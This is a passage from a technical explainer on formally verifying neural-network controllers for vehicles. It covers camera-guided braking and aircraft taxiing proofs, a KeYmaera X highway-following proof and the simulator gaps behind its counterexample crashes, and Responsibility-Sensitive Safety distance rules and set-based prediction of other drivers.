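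The images came from 240 drives in the CARLA driving simulator, 150 of them for training and the rest for validation and testing. The sun stayed still during each drive. In the proof, however, z can take a new value at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second. This makes safety harder to prove, but a cell verified as safe is also safe under steady light, because the allowed sequences include every one in which the sun stays still. A crash found in simulation is less conclusive, since it may require impossibly fast changes in light.

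### Four kinds of analysis

Akinwande and colleagues divide the braking problem into the same 10,000 cells and start with falsification. They simulate 5,000 random runs from each cell and mark the whole cell unsafe if any run ends in a crash.

The remaining cells go through forward analysis, which bounds the distance and speed one step at a time. A cell passes if the bounds show that the car must stop before reaching the obstacle. If the bounds are too loose, the program adjusts the lines that enclose the network's curves or splits the cell into smaller pieces, usually up to 36, but 144 for three cells of the grey benchmark. Symbolic analysis then joins several steps, as Cai and colleagues did.

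The last method, backward analysis, starts from a crash and computes which states could lead to it in the time left. If the forward set contains none of these states at some intermediate step, the cell is safe. For example, the modelled car slows at 2.53 m/s² even with the brakes off, so from 6 m/s it always stops within about 7.3 metres. Once forward analysis has shown that the car is moving slower than 6 m/s and is more than 8 metres away, it cannot crash, whatever images the controller receives.

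The table compares the results with the earlier ones.

| Work | Images | Commands per second | Cells verified | Cells with a crash | Cells unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Grey, from a GAN | 20 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Cai and colleagues | Grey, from a GAN | 10 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| Cai and colleagues | Colour, from a GAN | 10 | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Grey, from the same GAN | 20 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
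| Akinwande and colleagues | Colour, from the renderer | 20 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete result for grey images shows the strength of the combined analysis but not of the new renderer, because it uses the old GAN with its latents still limited to ±0.01. Backward analysis verified 3,774 of the cells and symbolic analysis only three, and Akinwande and colleagues cannot yet explain this imbalance. They compare their computing time of 1,043 hours on graphics processors with 374 hours for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues give that figure for a controller running at 10 commands a second.

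For colour images, the procedure resolved 82 per cent of the cells in 550 hours. Three of the remaining cells had been analysed without being resolved, and the rest had not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 hours. They describe this as the first verification result for the colour version, but the table includes an earlier one at 10 commands a second, so the claim is true only at 20 commands a second.

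The colour result also required a different perception network, because the original uses attention, an operation that verifiers can bound only loosely. In a ten-hour trial, the procedure verified 120 cells with a simpler convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the convolutional network.

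### What the braking proof covers

Sun height is the only visual condition that varies in the colour model. All the training images come from one simulated town, and no latent variable represents rain, fog, a dirty lens or the colour of the car ahead. The renderer also produces each image without using earlier frames, whereas a real camera may take several frames to adjust its exposure after leaving a tunnel.

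The car model is as simple as those in the standard benchmarks. The car decelerates at 2.53 + 5.40u m/s², where u is the braking command from 0 to 1, and the model includes no disturbance. Full braking gives 7.93 m/s², almost exactly the dry-road figure in the earlier stopping example, so the proof does not cover a wet road.

These numbers also determine much of the result regardless of the network's commands. Even with full braking at every step, the car cannot stop in time from about 32 per cent of the starting states, which account for most of the cells with crashes. It would stop in time without any braking from nearly two-fifths of the states, because it loses speed so quickly by itself. The network's commands decide the outcome only in the remaining 29 per cent or so. The network does well there on the grey images, since the car is safe from 65 per cent of all cells and at most 68 per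 cent of the states can be safe.

Finally, Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds account for rounding errors inside the software library that computes them.

### From generated images to a real camera

Applying any of these proofs to a vehicle requires assuming that the generator's images resemble the simulator's and that the simulator's images resemble a real camera's. All the fidelity measurements in these studies concern the first assumption.

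Katz and colleagues calculated how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. Most distances were small, and the worst case was a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line. The test also showed that an alternative generator had learned to draw only the gaps between centreline dashes. They then simulated taxiing from nine starting positions, once with X-Plane images and once with generated ones, and the paths looked similar.

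Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on images left out of each generator's training. The table gives the root mean square error in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

| Task | Generator | Parameters | Brightness error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Renderer | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
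| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | Renderer | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | Renderer | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is convincing, because both generators were trained on the same collection of images and the GAN's training data even included the test images. The braking comparison is less fair to the GANs. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images, and if these came from a different simulated scene, their GANs would score badly on the new scene even if they had learned the original one well. The colour renderer was also given the sun's height in each test image, while the GAN's latents stayed at their central values.

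These average errors are also poor evidence for a safety proof, which requires the generator to produce every image that could cause a crash. An error of 0.118 may be harmless if spread over the sky, but not if it hides the brake lights of the car ahead. Geng and colleagues also compare the controller's behaviour, which is more relevant to safety. In their braking test, the average error in the command was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.123 for the GAN. Yet the car's path still differed from its path with the simulator's own images by 4.5 per cent of the state range, hardly better than the GAN's 5.3 per cent. Part of that difference may arise because the test used the stored image with the nearest distance instead of rendering a new one.

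The "real camera" in that paper is also a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their renderer to the camera it replaces, and they plan to train on real images. They cite robotics research from 2026 in which failures found in a learned world model also occurred on real hardware. This is encouraging for falsification but weak support for a proof, which also requires that every failure of the real system appear in the model.

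### Bounding the error instead of the image

Engineers can avoid generating images by assuming that the perception network's estimate is always within a certain distance of the truth. They can then treat the error as a disturbance in the proof, without modeling how it arose. They can measure such errors on real images wherever they have an independent record of the vehicle's position.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to the taxiing aircraft, with essentially the same steering rule. The paper defines V(x, t) as the smallest distance to the runway's edge during the rest of the run if the aircraft is in state x at time t and every later error is the worst one allowed. If V is positive, no allowed sequence of errors can push the aircraft off the runway. A program computes V on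 a grid, working backwards from the end of the run and choosing at each point the error that reduces V fastest. For three state variables with 101 grid points each, this took at most two seconds.

Lin and colleagues set the error limits to contain a chosen share of the errors observed on test images made in X-Plane. They then checked whether an aircraft starting on the centreline would stay on the runway for 20 seconds. The aircraft stayed on the runway when the limits covered up to 99.68 per cent of the errors, but it was no longer safe at 99.7 per cent, so the result depends on a few rare images. Some other choices of the two steering constants remained safe at 99.7 per cent, which makes the method also useful for design.

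They also verified a neural controller for a simulated lunar rover whose position error grows while it drives in the dark, and used the result to calculate how long the rover could safely leave its headlights off. For the conventional controller that the network imitates, they compared the worst-case calculation with 10,000 random simulations from each grid point. The random simulations missed many of the unsafe states, because a crash may require errors in the same direction for several seconds. Falsification by random sampling, which Akinwande and colleagues use to find most crashes, has the same weakness, although in their grey benchmark the later proofs left no cell unresolved.

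A single limit for all states is cautious, since it allows the largest error in every state and at every moment. The proof does not cover runs in which an error exceeds the limit, although most such errors would do no harm. If the aircraft uses one image a second and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 images has an error outside the 99.68 per cent limits is about 6 per cent.

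### Counting how often the network is wrong

If rare errors are unavoidable, one can estimate their probability instead. In the 2023 case study *Closed-loop analysis of vision-based autonomous systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a network's error frequencies on test images to calculate the probability that a camera-based system would crash, as Watson and colleagues did with lidar scans for the small racing car.

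The calculation needs no image generator, and it works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. But the test images have to represent the conditions in which the vehicle will operate and, as with the racing car, the usual form of the calculation treats each error as independent of the previous one.

Letting the sun's height change freely at every step made the braking proof stricter because it added possibilities, but assuming independence between steps in a probability calculation can make the system look much safer than it is. Suppose a network misjudges one image in a hundred, and an aircraft leaves the runway only after five errors in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of misjudging any given five images in a row is one in ten billion. If low sun causes all the errors and stays in the camera's view for the whole run, the chance is about one in a hundred.

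## A highway car: the proof, the simulator and the crashes between them

Unlike the stationary obstacle in the camera-guided braking studies, the vehicle ahead on a motorway is moving and may brake at any moment, and the trip may last for hours. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a rule keeps a car from hitting the one ahead, however long the trip lasts. They then checked two neural controllers against this rule. Each had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash, but each broke the rule in thousands of regions of its input space. Prebet and colleagues trace much of this to a model-to-simulation gap, meaning differences between the model in the proof and the simulator used for training.

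The task came from a challenge at ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. The organisers supplied a written specification, a traffic simulator called highway-env and some trained networks.

### Traffic written as a program

The model is written in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems that combine a computer's decisions with physical motion. A dL program can set a variable, pick any value that passes a test, or let quantities change for a while according to a differential equation. The formula

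[α] φ

means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. If φ states that the cars are at least one car length apart, the formula is a safety claim. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks every step of its proof.

For two cars in a single lane, the program has this structure:

(other car chooses; controlled car chooses or waits; both cars move)*

The star means that the cycle can repeat any number of times. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment to any value within its physical limits. The controlled car must make a new choice at least every T seconds, but the intervals can vary. Between choices, each car's speed changes at the chosen rate. Neither car reverses or exceeds a common speed limit. When the controlled car brakes, its deceleration may be anything from a guaranteed minimum to a maximum, so the proof doesn't depend on an exact braking strength.

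The model contains a control envelope rather than a particular controller. The envelope describes every choice that is safe in each state. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for computing such envelopes automatically, gives the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it is far enough from that point.

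### How much room the car needs

Suppose the controlled car is travelling at speed v₁ behind a car travelling at v₂. The controlled car can always brake at b or harder, and the car ahead never brakes harder than B, where B ≥ b. The model treats each car as a point, so let d be the distance between the two points minus one car length.

The worst thing the car ahead can do is brake at B immediately, which stops it after v₂²/2B metres. If the controlled car brakes immediately too, it needs at most v₁²/2b metres, so it is safe if

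d > v₁²/2b − v₂²/2B

Comparing stopping points is enough here. Because b is no larger than B, the gap during braking never falls below the smaller of its starting and final values.

If the controlled car instead chooses an acceleration a, it may keep it for T seconds before it can react. It then travels v₁T + ½aT² metres, reaches a speed of v₁ + aT, and has to stop from there. The condition becomes

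d > v₁T + ½aT² + (v₁ + aT)²/2b − v₂²/2B

A separate version covers a car that brakes gently but still stops within T seconds.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with T = 1 second, b = 3 m/s² and B = 5 m/s². If the controlled car coasts, it travels 20 metres before it can react and up to 66.7 metres while braking. The car ahead needs 40 metres to stop, so the gap must exceed 46.7 metres. The delay accounts for 20 of those metres and the difference in braking strength for the other 26.7. If both cars were certain to brake at 5 m/s², 20 metres would be enough.

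At this speed, the standard cruise-control benchmark requires a gap of 38 metres, which is too small under these assumptions. Prebet and colleagues use a condition similar to the following-distance requirement in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules.

### Safety for a trip of any length

The proof relies on an invariant about a hypothetical emergency in which the car ahead brakes as hard as possible from now on, while the controlled car keeps its current acceleration until its next choice is due and then brakes at b. The invariant requires the two cars to stop more than a car length apart.

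Once this condition holds, nothing in the model can break it, however many choices the controlled car makes. The car ahead cannot break it by changing its acceleration, because the condition already covers the worst case. Driving on for a moment does not break it either, because the emergency plan already includes that stretch of driving. When the controlled car makes a new choice, the envelope allows only accelerations that preserve the condition, and braking is always one of them.

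This proof examines a single control cycle that starts from any permitted state, so error does not accumulate from one cycle to the next as it does with the reachability tools. It also leaves T, b, B and the other constants as letters, so it holds for any values in the permitted order. KeYmaera X checks the eight proofs in the paper in about three minutes, although people had to find the invariant and write the instructions that guide the prover.

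Prebet and colleagues also prove the case where the controlled car is ahead and must not be hit from behind. They describe the motion as seen by an observer travelling at the speed limit, which turns the problem into a mirror image of the first one. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates as hard as it can.

### From the proof to the network

A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that compares the variables' values before and after a choice. If the formula is true, the proof covers that choice. If we use the figures above and let the car speed up only at 3 m/s², the formula amounts to the following rules for two cars travelling at 20 m/s.

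| Gap beyond one car length | Choices that the proof covers |
|---|---|
| More than 69.7 m | Accelerate, coast or brake |
| 46.7 to 69.7 m | Coast or brake |
| 26.7 to 46.7 m | Brake |
| Less than 26.7 m | None, because even braking may not prevent a crash |

A runtime monitor can check the formula while the car is driving and replace any forbidden choice with braking. VeriPhy generates such monitors, together with a proof that their computer arithmetic is correct. Shielding is less drastic than braking after every forbidden choice. The networks in this study score three actions (brake, coast and accelerate), and the car normally takes the highest-scoring one. A shield called Justified Speculative Control takes the highest-scoring action that the formula allows, so the car may still be able to coast when the network wrongly gives accelerating the highest score.

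The formula can also serve to verify the network before anyone deploys it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved that a network inherits the envelope's guarantee if it satisfies

invariant → monitor formula

for every input. In other words, whenever the state satisfies the invariant, the network's choice must satisfy the formula. This statement contains no differential equations, because the dL proof has already dealt with the motion, so a tool only has to examine the network.

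The formula contains squares of speeds, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool, NCubeV, that encloses the curved boundaries between straight lines and then checks each suspected violation exactly. It can list every violation as a set of counterexample regions. Within each region, the network is a single linear function and at least one input breaks the rule.

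They used it on the networks from VerticalCAS, the aircraft benchmark that the standard competition checks for only ten seconds. For intruders in level flight, two of the eight networks never give advice that leads to a near-collision if the encounter starts within the invariant. The other six have between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one of them, the network first outputs advice to climb, then reverses it and causes a near-collision six seconds later.

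### Crashes that ordinary testing missed

Prebet and colleagues trained their first network, which has two layers of 256 neurons, in highway-env. They tested it on its own, with a monitor and with a shield, for 1,000 runs each. Every run started from a state that satisfies the invariant. In one set of tests, the car ahead drove as it normally does in the simulator. In the other, it made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its guaranteed minimum braking. The table combines figures from their paper and their conference presentation. The reward is the simulator's score for good driving.

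| Car ahead | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal simulated driver | No crashes, reward 17.63 | No crashes, reward 16.72 | No crashes, reward 17.63 |
| Emergency stop | 996 crashes, reward 5.44 | No crashes, reward 16.47 | No crashes, reward 16.47 |

The network appeared to drive perfectly in ordinary traffic but crashed almost every time the car ahead stopped hard. All these crashes were avoidable, because the runs started within the invariant. The monitor and the shield both prevented them. In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, while the shield did not measurably reduce it.

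Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network on more emergencies. In each control round, a car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80 per cent of the starting states satisfied the invariant. They also made the network much smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time can grow exponentially with a network's size. To simplify the task, they fixed both b and B at 5 m/s². This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a car that braked hard.

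Both networks failed verification. For each counterexample region, NCubeV gives one representative input, which the researchers used as a starting point for simulations.

| Network | Cars in the scene | Verification time | Counterexample regions | Crashes, normal driver ahead | Crashes, emergency stop ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3.6 hours | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second | 2 to 5 | 1.9 hours | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

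A counterexample is a state in which the network's choice could lead to a crash if the car ahead behaves in the worst possible way. Many counterexamples cause no crash in simulation because the car ahead may behave less dangerously there. The number of regions also does not measure how dangerous a network is, because a region can be tiny and a larger network tends to divide its inputs into more regions.

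The second network's 1,000 test runs without a crash are compatible with its 8,713 crashes because the two results come from different starting states. If the underlying crash rate in the tests had been above 0.3 per cent, the chance of 1,000 runs without a crash would have been less than 5 per cent. But that 0.3 per cent bound applies only to situations the test generator tends to produce. NCubeV searches every state within the invariant, however rarely the generator would produce it.

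### What the training left out

The cars around the controlled one follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers published in 2000 to study congestion. In its usual form, a driver at speed v accelerates at

a [1 − (v/v*)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v* the speed the driver would like, s the gap to the next car and s* the gap the driver would like. The preferred gap grows with the driver's speed and with how fast the driver is closing in on the next car. On an empty road, the last term vanishes, so the driver settles smoothly at the preferred speed and has no reason to brake. Hard braking occurs only if the driver comes up quickly on something slower.

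This is a reasonable way to reproduce traffic jams, but a network that learns by trial and error among such drivers rarely encounters an emergency stop, so following closely earns a good score with almost no penalty. Prebet and colleagues identify two further gaps in the training. The simulator always gave the controlled car its full braking power, although the specification allows less, and it seems to have started runs from only a small part of the permitted states. The limited starting states would explain why the first network crashed 538 times behind normal simulated drivers after no crashes in testing.

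The second network's training added the missing emergencies, and test crashes behind a braking car fell from 996 to none. Its remaining failures have no single clear cause. It was also far smaller than the first network and came from a single training process of up to 40,000 steps, so the experiment cannot separate the simulator's effect from those of size and training.

### A brake that accelerates

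Another discrepancy affected the networks the organisers supplied. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration for those networks, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then brings the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. For the same reason, the action for going faster can slow the car down.

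The proof did not apply to these networks because it assumes that braking slows the car. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by inspecting the simulator manually. They then switched to a setting with direct control of acceleration and trained their own networks, so the mismatch did not cause the crashes in the tables. They also warn of a similar problem in the new setting, which takes a pair of numbers as the range of accelerations. If the user supplies a list of actions instead, the simulator uses a different set of accelerations without warning.

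### Crashes caused by arithmetic

Some crashes seemed to contradict the proof. The researchers replayed the second network's crashes with the controlled car braking as hard as it could from the start. It still crashed in 181 runs behind normal drivers and 40 behind braking drivers, although according to the theorem, braking from those states is safe.

The cause was the simulator's use of Euler steps, the same approximation that changed the behaviour of some standard benchmarks. In its simplest form, the method holds a car's speed constant during each step and updates it at the end, so a braking car travels slightly too far in every step. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 metres per second should stop after 90 metres, but in a simulation with ten steps per second it travels 91.5. A car ahead that brakes at the same rate from 10 metres per second travels 10.5 metres instead of 10. The simulated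 gap between the stopped cars is therefore one metre too small, which can turn a near miss into a collision. With a hundred steps per second, the error in the gap shrinks to 10 centimetres.

Prebet and colleagues show an example in which the crash disappears when they increase the resolution from ten to a hundred steps per second. But in almost all cases, crashes caused by the network remained at the finer resolution. Coarse time steps therefore explain the apparent contradiction with the proof, but not the networks' failures.

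### Is the model or the simulator at fault?

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong throughout, and they acknowledge that this will not always be justified. They ask whether they should have built a different model instead of changing the network's actions. Their choice fit the specification, which described direct control of acceleration. But many real cars have a cruise control that follows a target speed. For such a car, the simulator's original setting could be more realistic, and using it would mean adding the speed controller to the model and proving safety again.

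The Euler errors are easier to blame on the simulator, since no real car moves in jumps of a tenth of a second. Whether the simulated drivers are suitable depends on what the simulator is for. A model of typical traffic is useful for measuring how smoothly or quickly a car drives, but a safety proof has to include the rare driver who stops hard. A training simulator needs both kinds of driver if the network is to learn to drive well in typical traffic and to avoid hitting a car that stops hard.

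Justified Speculative Control is supposed to act only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, because the proof covers only that case. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched off the shield in most states. The researchers replaced it with a check that the current state satisfies the invariant, and loosened the limits on speed because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. The runs without crashes are good evidence that the rule works well even when some of its assumptions fail, but the theorem does not strictly cover those runs.

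The study concludes that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers, and its evidence supports this well for the networks the researchers trained. It has no measurements from a real car, so making the simulator agree with the specification would still not show that either resembles a real motorway.

### When the brakes or the numbers are slightly off

A proof in dL uses exact real numbers, but small computers in vehicles often use fixed-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits after the point. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* (Thevendhriya, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024) notes that current safety verification does not account for fixed-point numbers. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that small errors can also undermine the rule that the network has to follow.

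Their simplest example is a robot that can only move towards a wall. At distance p, it may choose any speed v for which p − Tv is at least zero. With exact arithmetic, it never hits the wall. But if the actual speed can exceed the chosen one by even a tiny amount, the robot may creep forwards when it chooses a speed of zero. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the errors can continue for as long as the robot runs. The rule becomes workable if the robot can also move backwards.

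Teuber and colleagues express this as a game. One player, Demon, picks the control actions, and the other, Angel, picks the errors and the behaviour of the surroundings. A control envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the system safe. The 2024 cruise-control envelope, in which the car ahead drives at constant speed, was not robust because it relied on the controlled car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and verified a network with 256 neurons for acceleration errors of up to 1.0 in the model's units. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without errors.

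A network that chooses among three actions poses a different difficulty. Near the boundary between two actions, any error can change the choice, so the proof has to show that both actions are safe there. One such network passed verification with output errors of up to 0.01.

Finally, they used the tool Daisy to produce fixed-point code whose error stays within the verified bound. That bound also has to cover actuator errors, so if rounding uses all of it, none is left for imperfect brakes. The highway model already tolerates variation in the brakes because it relies only on the guaranteed minimum braking, but it still treats coasting as an acceleration of exactly zero.

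### One straight lane and perfect sensors

The highway proof assumes that the controlled car has exact measurements of both cars' positions and speeds. In the 20-metre-per-second example, a sensor that reads the other car's speed as 21 instead of 20 overstates that car's stopping distance by 4.1 metres, so the controlled car would follow 4.1 metres too closely. An error in the measured gap changes the following distance by the same amount.

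The model also treats the two cars' brakes as independent. If ice might reduce the controlled car's braking to 1 m/s², the required gap while coasting rises from 46.7 to 180 metres, because the model still lets the car ahead brake with full grip on the same road. The gap also depends on how hard the car ahead can brake. It rises to 61.7 metres if that car brakes at 8 m/s², the dry-road figure from the first stopping example, and to 86.7 metres if it hits an obstacle and stops dead. For scenes with more than two cars, the verification avoids part of this problem by assuming that each car ahead is slower than the one in front of it.

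The road is straight and has one lane, so nobody can cut in. If another driver pulled in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, the controlled car would immediately be outside the invariant. Braking would still be the best response, but the proof would no longer guarantee that it is enough. Only data from real roads can show how often drivers cut in like this.

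## How to reason about unpredictable drivers

The highway proof assumed that the car ahead never brakes harder than a stated limit and that nobody changes lanes. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but what drivers do depends mostly on habit, attention and what they expect others to do. Researchers can represent drivers in a proof in four main ways. They can set limits on a few quantities, such as braking, or compute every motion that physics and traffic law allow. They can learn from recordings how likely each motion is, or model drivers as having their own aims and reacting to what the controlled car does.

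### Limits that a reasonable driver would assume

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot avoid a collision if one of them swerves into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would make it impossible to drive in normal traffic. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore requires only that the car never causes an accident. RSS expresses in mathematics the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Careful drivers assume that others will use only part of the range of behaviour that is physically possible, and RSS puts numbers on what they may assume.

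The rules deal with hitting the car in front, reckless cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility, and the duty to avoid an accident if that is possible without causing another. The rule about the car in front sets a minimum distance:

d = v₁T + ½aT² + (v₁ + aT)²/2b − v₂²/2B

If the result is negative, the distance is zero. This is nearly the same condition as in the highway proof. As before, b is the rear car's guaranteed braking and B is the front car's hardest braking, but a is now the greatest acceleration the rear car might apply during its response time T, regardless of its actual acceleration.

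Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the response takes 1 second, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second. It can then brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The distance is

30 + 1 + 32²/8 − 30²/16 = 102.75 metres

Nothing in this calculation is hard to prove, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

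| Assumption changed | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| Response time of half a second | 79 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 84 m |
| 10 per cent downhill slope, which costs both cars about 1 m/s² of braking | 137 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 159 m |

Under RSS, a gap shorter than d is dangerous and requires a proper response. The car has T seconds to react, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the one in front. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap and ends without a collision, either at another safe gap or at a standstill.

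The argument also works in traffic, because the car can calculate a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. This depends on RSS not requiring a car to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind. If it did, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only if the distances along and across the road are both too small, so cars may still drive side by side in neighbouring lanes.

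The case study *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of the RSS rules for motion along the road. It uses KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the highway study, and turns the proved model into Python code that can be compared with simulated cars. The proof is the strongest evidence that RSS is mathematically sound, but it does not support any particular value of B.

When two cars drive towards each other, RSS relies on both of them braking. Suppose each approaches at 20 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the car in its correct lane then brakes at 3 m/s² and the one in the wrong lane at 4 m/s², they need about 183 metres between them to avoid a crash. If the driver in the wrong lane never brakes, no distance is enough, and the theorem establishes only who was responsible for the crash.

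### Who chooses the numbers

A driver cannot know how well the brakes of the car in front work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if that car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B, the proof no longer applies and there may be an accident. A very large B makes this unlikely but leads to extremely defensive driving. They want regulators to choose values like B, which could differ between robots and people and between dry and icy roads. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends this flexibility on the grounds that people already assume the car ahead won't brake like a race car, and that each society can choose its own balance between safety and usefulness.

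*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that the formula needs correct measurements of the cars, the slope and the road surface, and that few people would want a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many narrow regions and proving safety in each one. This allows a shorter distance on dry roads, but the car then has to recognise ice before it brakes.

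In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) reports that the standard lists the minimum assumptions for each kind of situation, expressed as limits on quantities such as speed, acceleration and heading. When one car follows another, the only listed assumption is a limit on how hard the leader brakes. Each limit should cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, meaning behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

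Certad and colleagues tried to obtain values for the limits from almost three hours of drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, which show 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They took the most extreme value they found for each limit. In 328 cases where a car followed another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.0 m/s², a quarter of the limit in the RSS example.

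Using 2.0 as B would be dangerous. At the campus speed limit of 13.9 metres per second, the earlier RSS assumptions require a gap of 34 metres. With B at 2.0, the formula gives zero because its derivation assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car's guaranteed minimum, which is no longer true. A direct calculation gives about 6 metres, and a car following at that distance could hit the first driver who made an emergency stop. The 328 cases included no emergency stops, but this is weak reassurance, because such stops could still occur in almost one case in a hundred.

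How the researchers select cases can also make people look safer than they are. For pedestrians beside the car, the highest sideways speed was 0.22 metres per second, far below walking pace. But this situation includes only people whose paths are not expected to cross the car's, and those who walk into the road count as a different situation, so the low limit partly follows from the definition. Applying that limit to everybody on the pavement would mean assuming that nobody steps off the kerb.

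Recordings also show how well drivers keep their distance. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from Waymo's Open Motion recordings and scored drivers against a safety-distance rule, with 1 for full compliance. Just over half of the drivers complied fully, and the rest complied only partly. Scores below 0.4 were rare, and some of the lowest come from faulty detections in which vehicles appear to overlap. The rule comes from traffic regulations, so the scores don't measure how many drivers would break the RSS distance. At 30 metres per second, the two-second gap that many driving instructors recommend is 60 metres. A driver who keeps this gap meets the RSS requirement if their car can always brake at 6 m/s², but is 43 metres too close if it can only be relied on to brake at 4 m/s².

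The proof that the car won't hit the one in front depends only on the front car's braking, so it still holds when other drivers follow too closely. Those drivers do undermine the further result that no accidents happen if everybody complies, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes universal compliance as unrealistic, but still uses RSS to decide who is responsible for a simulated crash.

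### Every motion that the law allows

Althoff and colleagues' set-based prediction uses reachable sets to compute every place that each road user could occupy at each future moment. Physics restricts this set by limiting how fast a car can accelerate, brake and turn. Traffic law restricts it further, for instance by ruling out driving against the traffic.

If a car travelling at 30 m/s can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and has to stay in its lane, then after three seconds it will be between 54 and 99 metres further along that lane. Without the lane rule, the set of positions it could reach would spread across the whole carriageway. If a driver breaks a rule, the program can drop that rule for that driver and compute a larger set from then on.

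Online verification uses these sets while the car is driving. The car keeps an emergency manoeuvre ready that would bring it to a safe stop without entering any place another road user might occupy. Before it drives the next stretch of its intended path, it computes a new emergency manoeuvre from the end of that stretch. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it carries out the manoeuvre it already has. The car therefore always has a safe manoeuvre available, provided that other road users stay within their sets.

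Any planner, including an unverified neural network, can propose the intended path. In 2020, Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich reported tests of such a safety layer on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even when the planner ignored other road users. The tests are good evidence for dividing the work between planner and checker, but they don't show how often real drivers leave the sets, which is the main way this guarantee can fail. For example, a driver who runs a red light may enter the junction before the program detects anything that would make it stop assuming that drivers obey red lights.

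### A van that has to merge

Both of these approaches have to allow for unlikely behaviour, which is the biggest problem when a car needs other drivers to make room. Suppose a heavily loaded self-driving van can manage only 25 metres per second and its lane is about to end. A driver in the next lane is 20 metres behind, travelling at 30 metres per second. If the van moves over and neither vehicle changes speed, they collide after four seconds. Most drivers would brake without much thought, and if she begins after one second, braking at 1.25 m/s² is enough to leave 5 metres between them.

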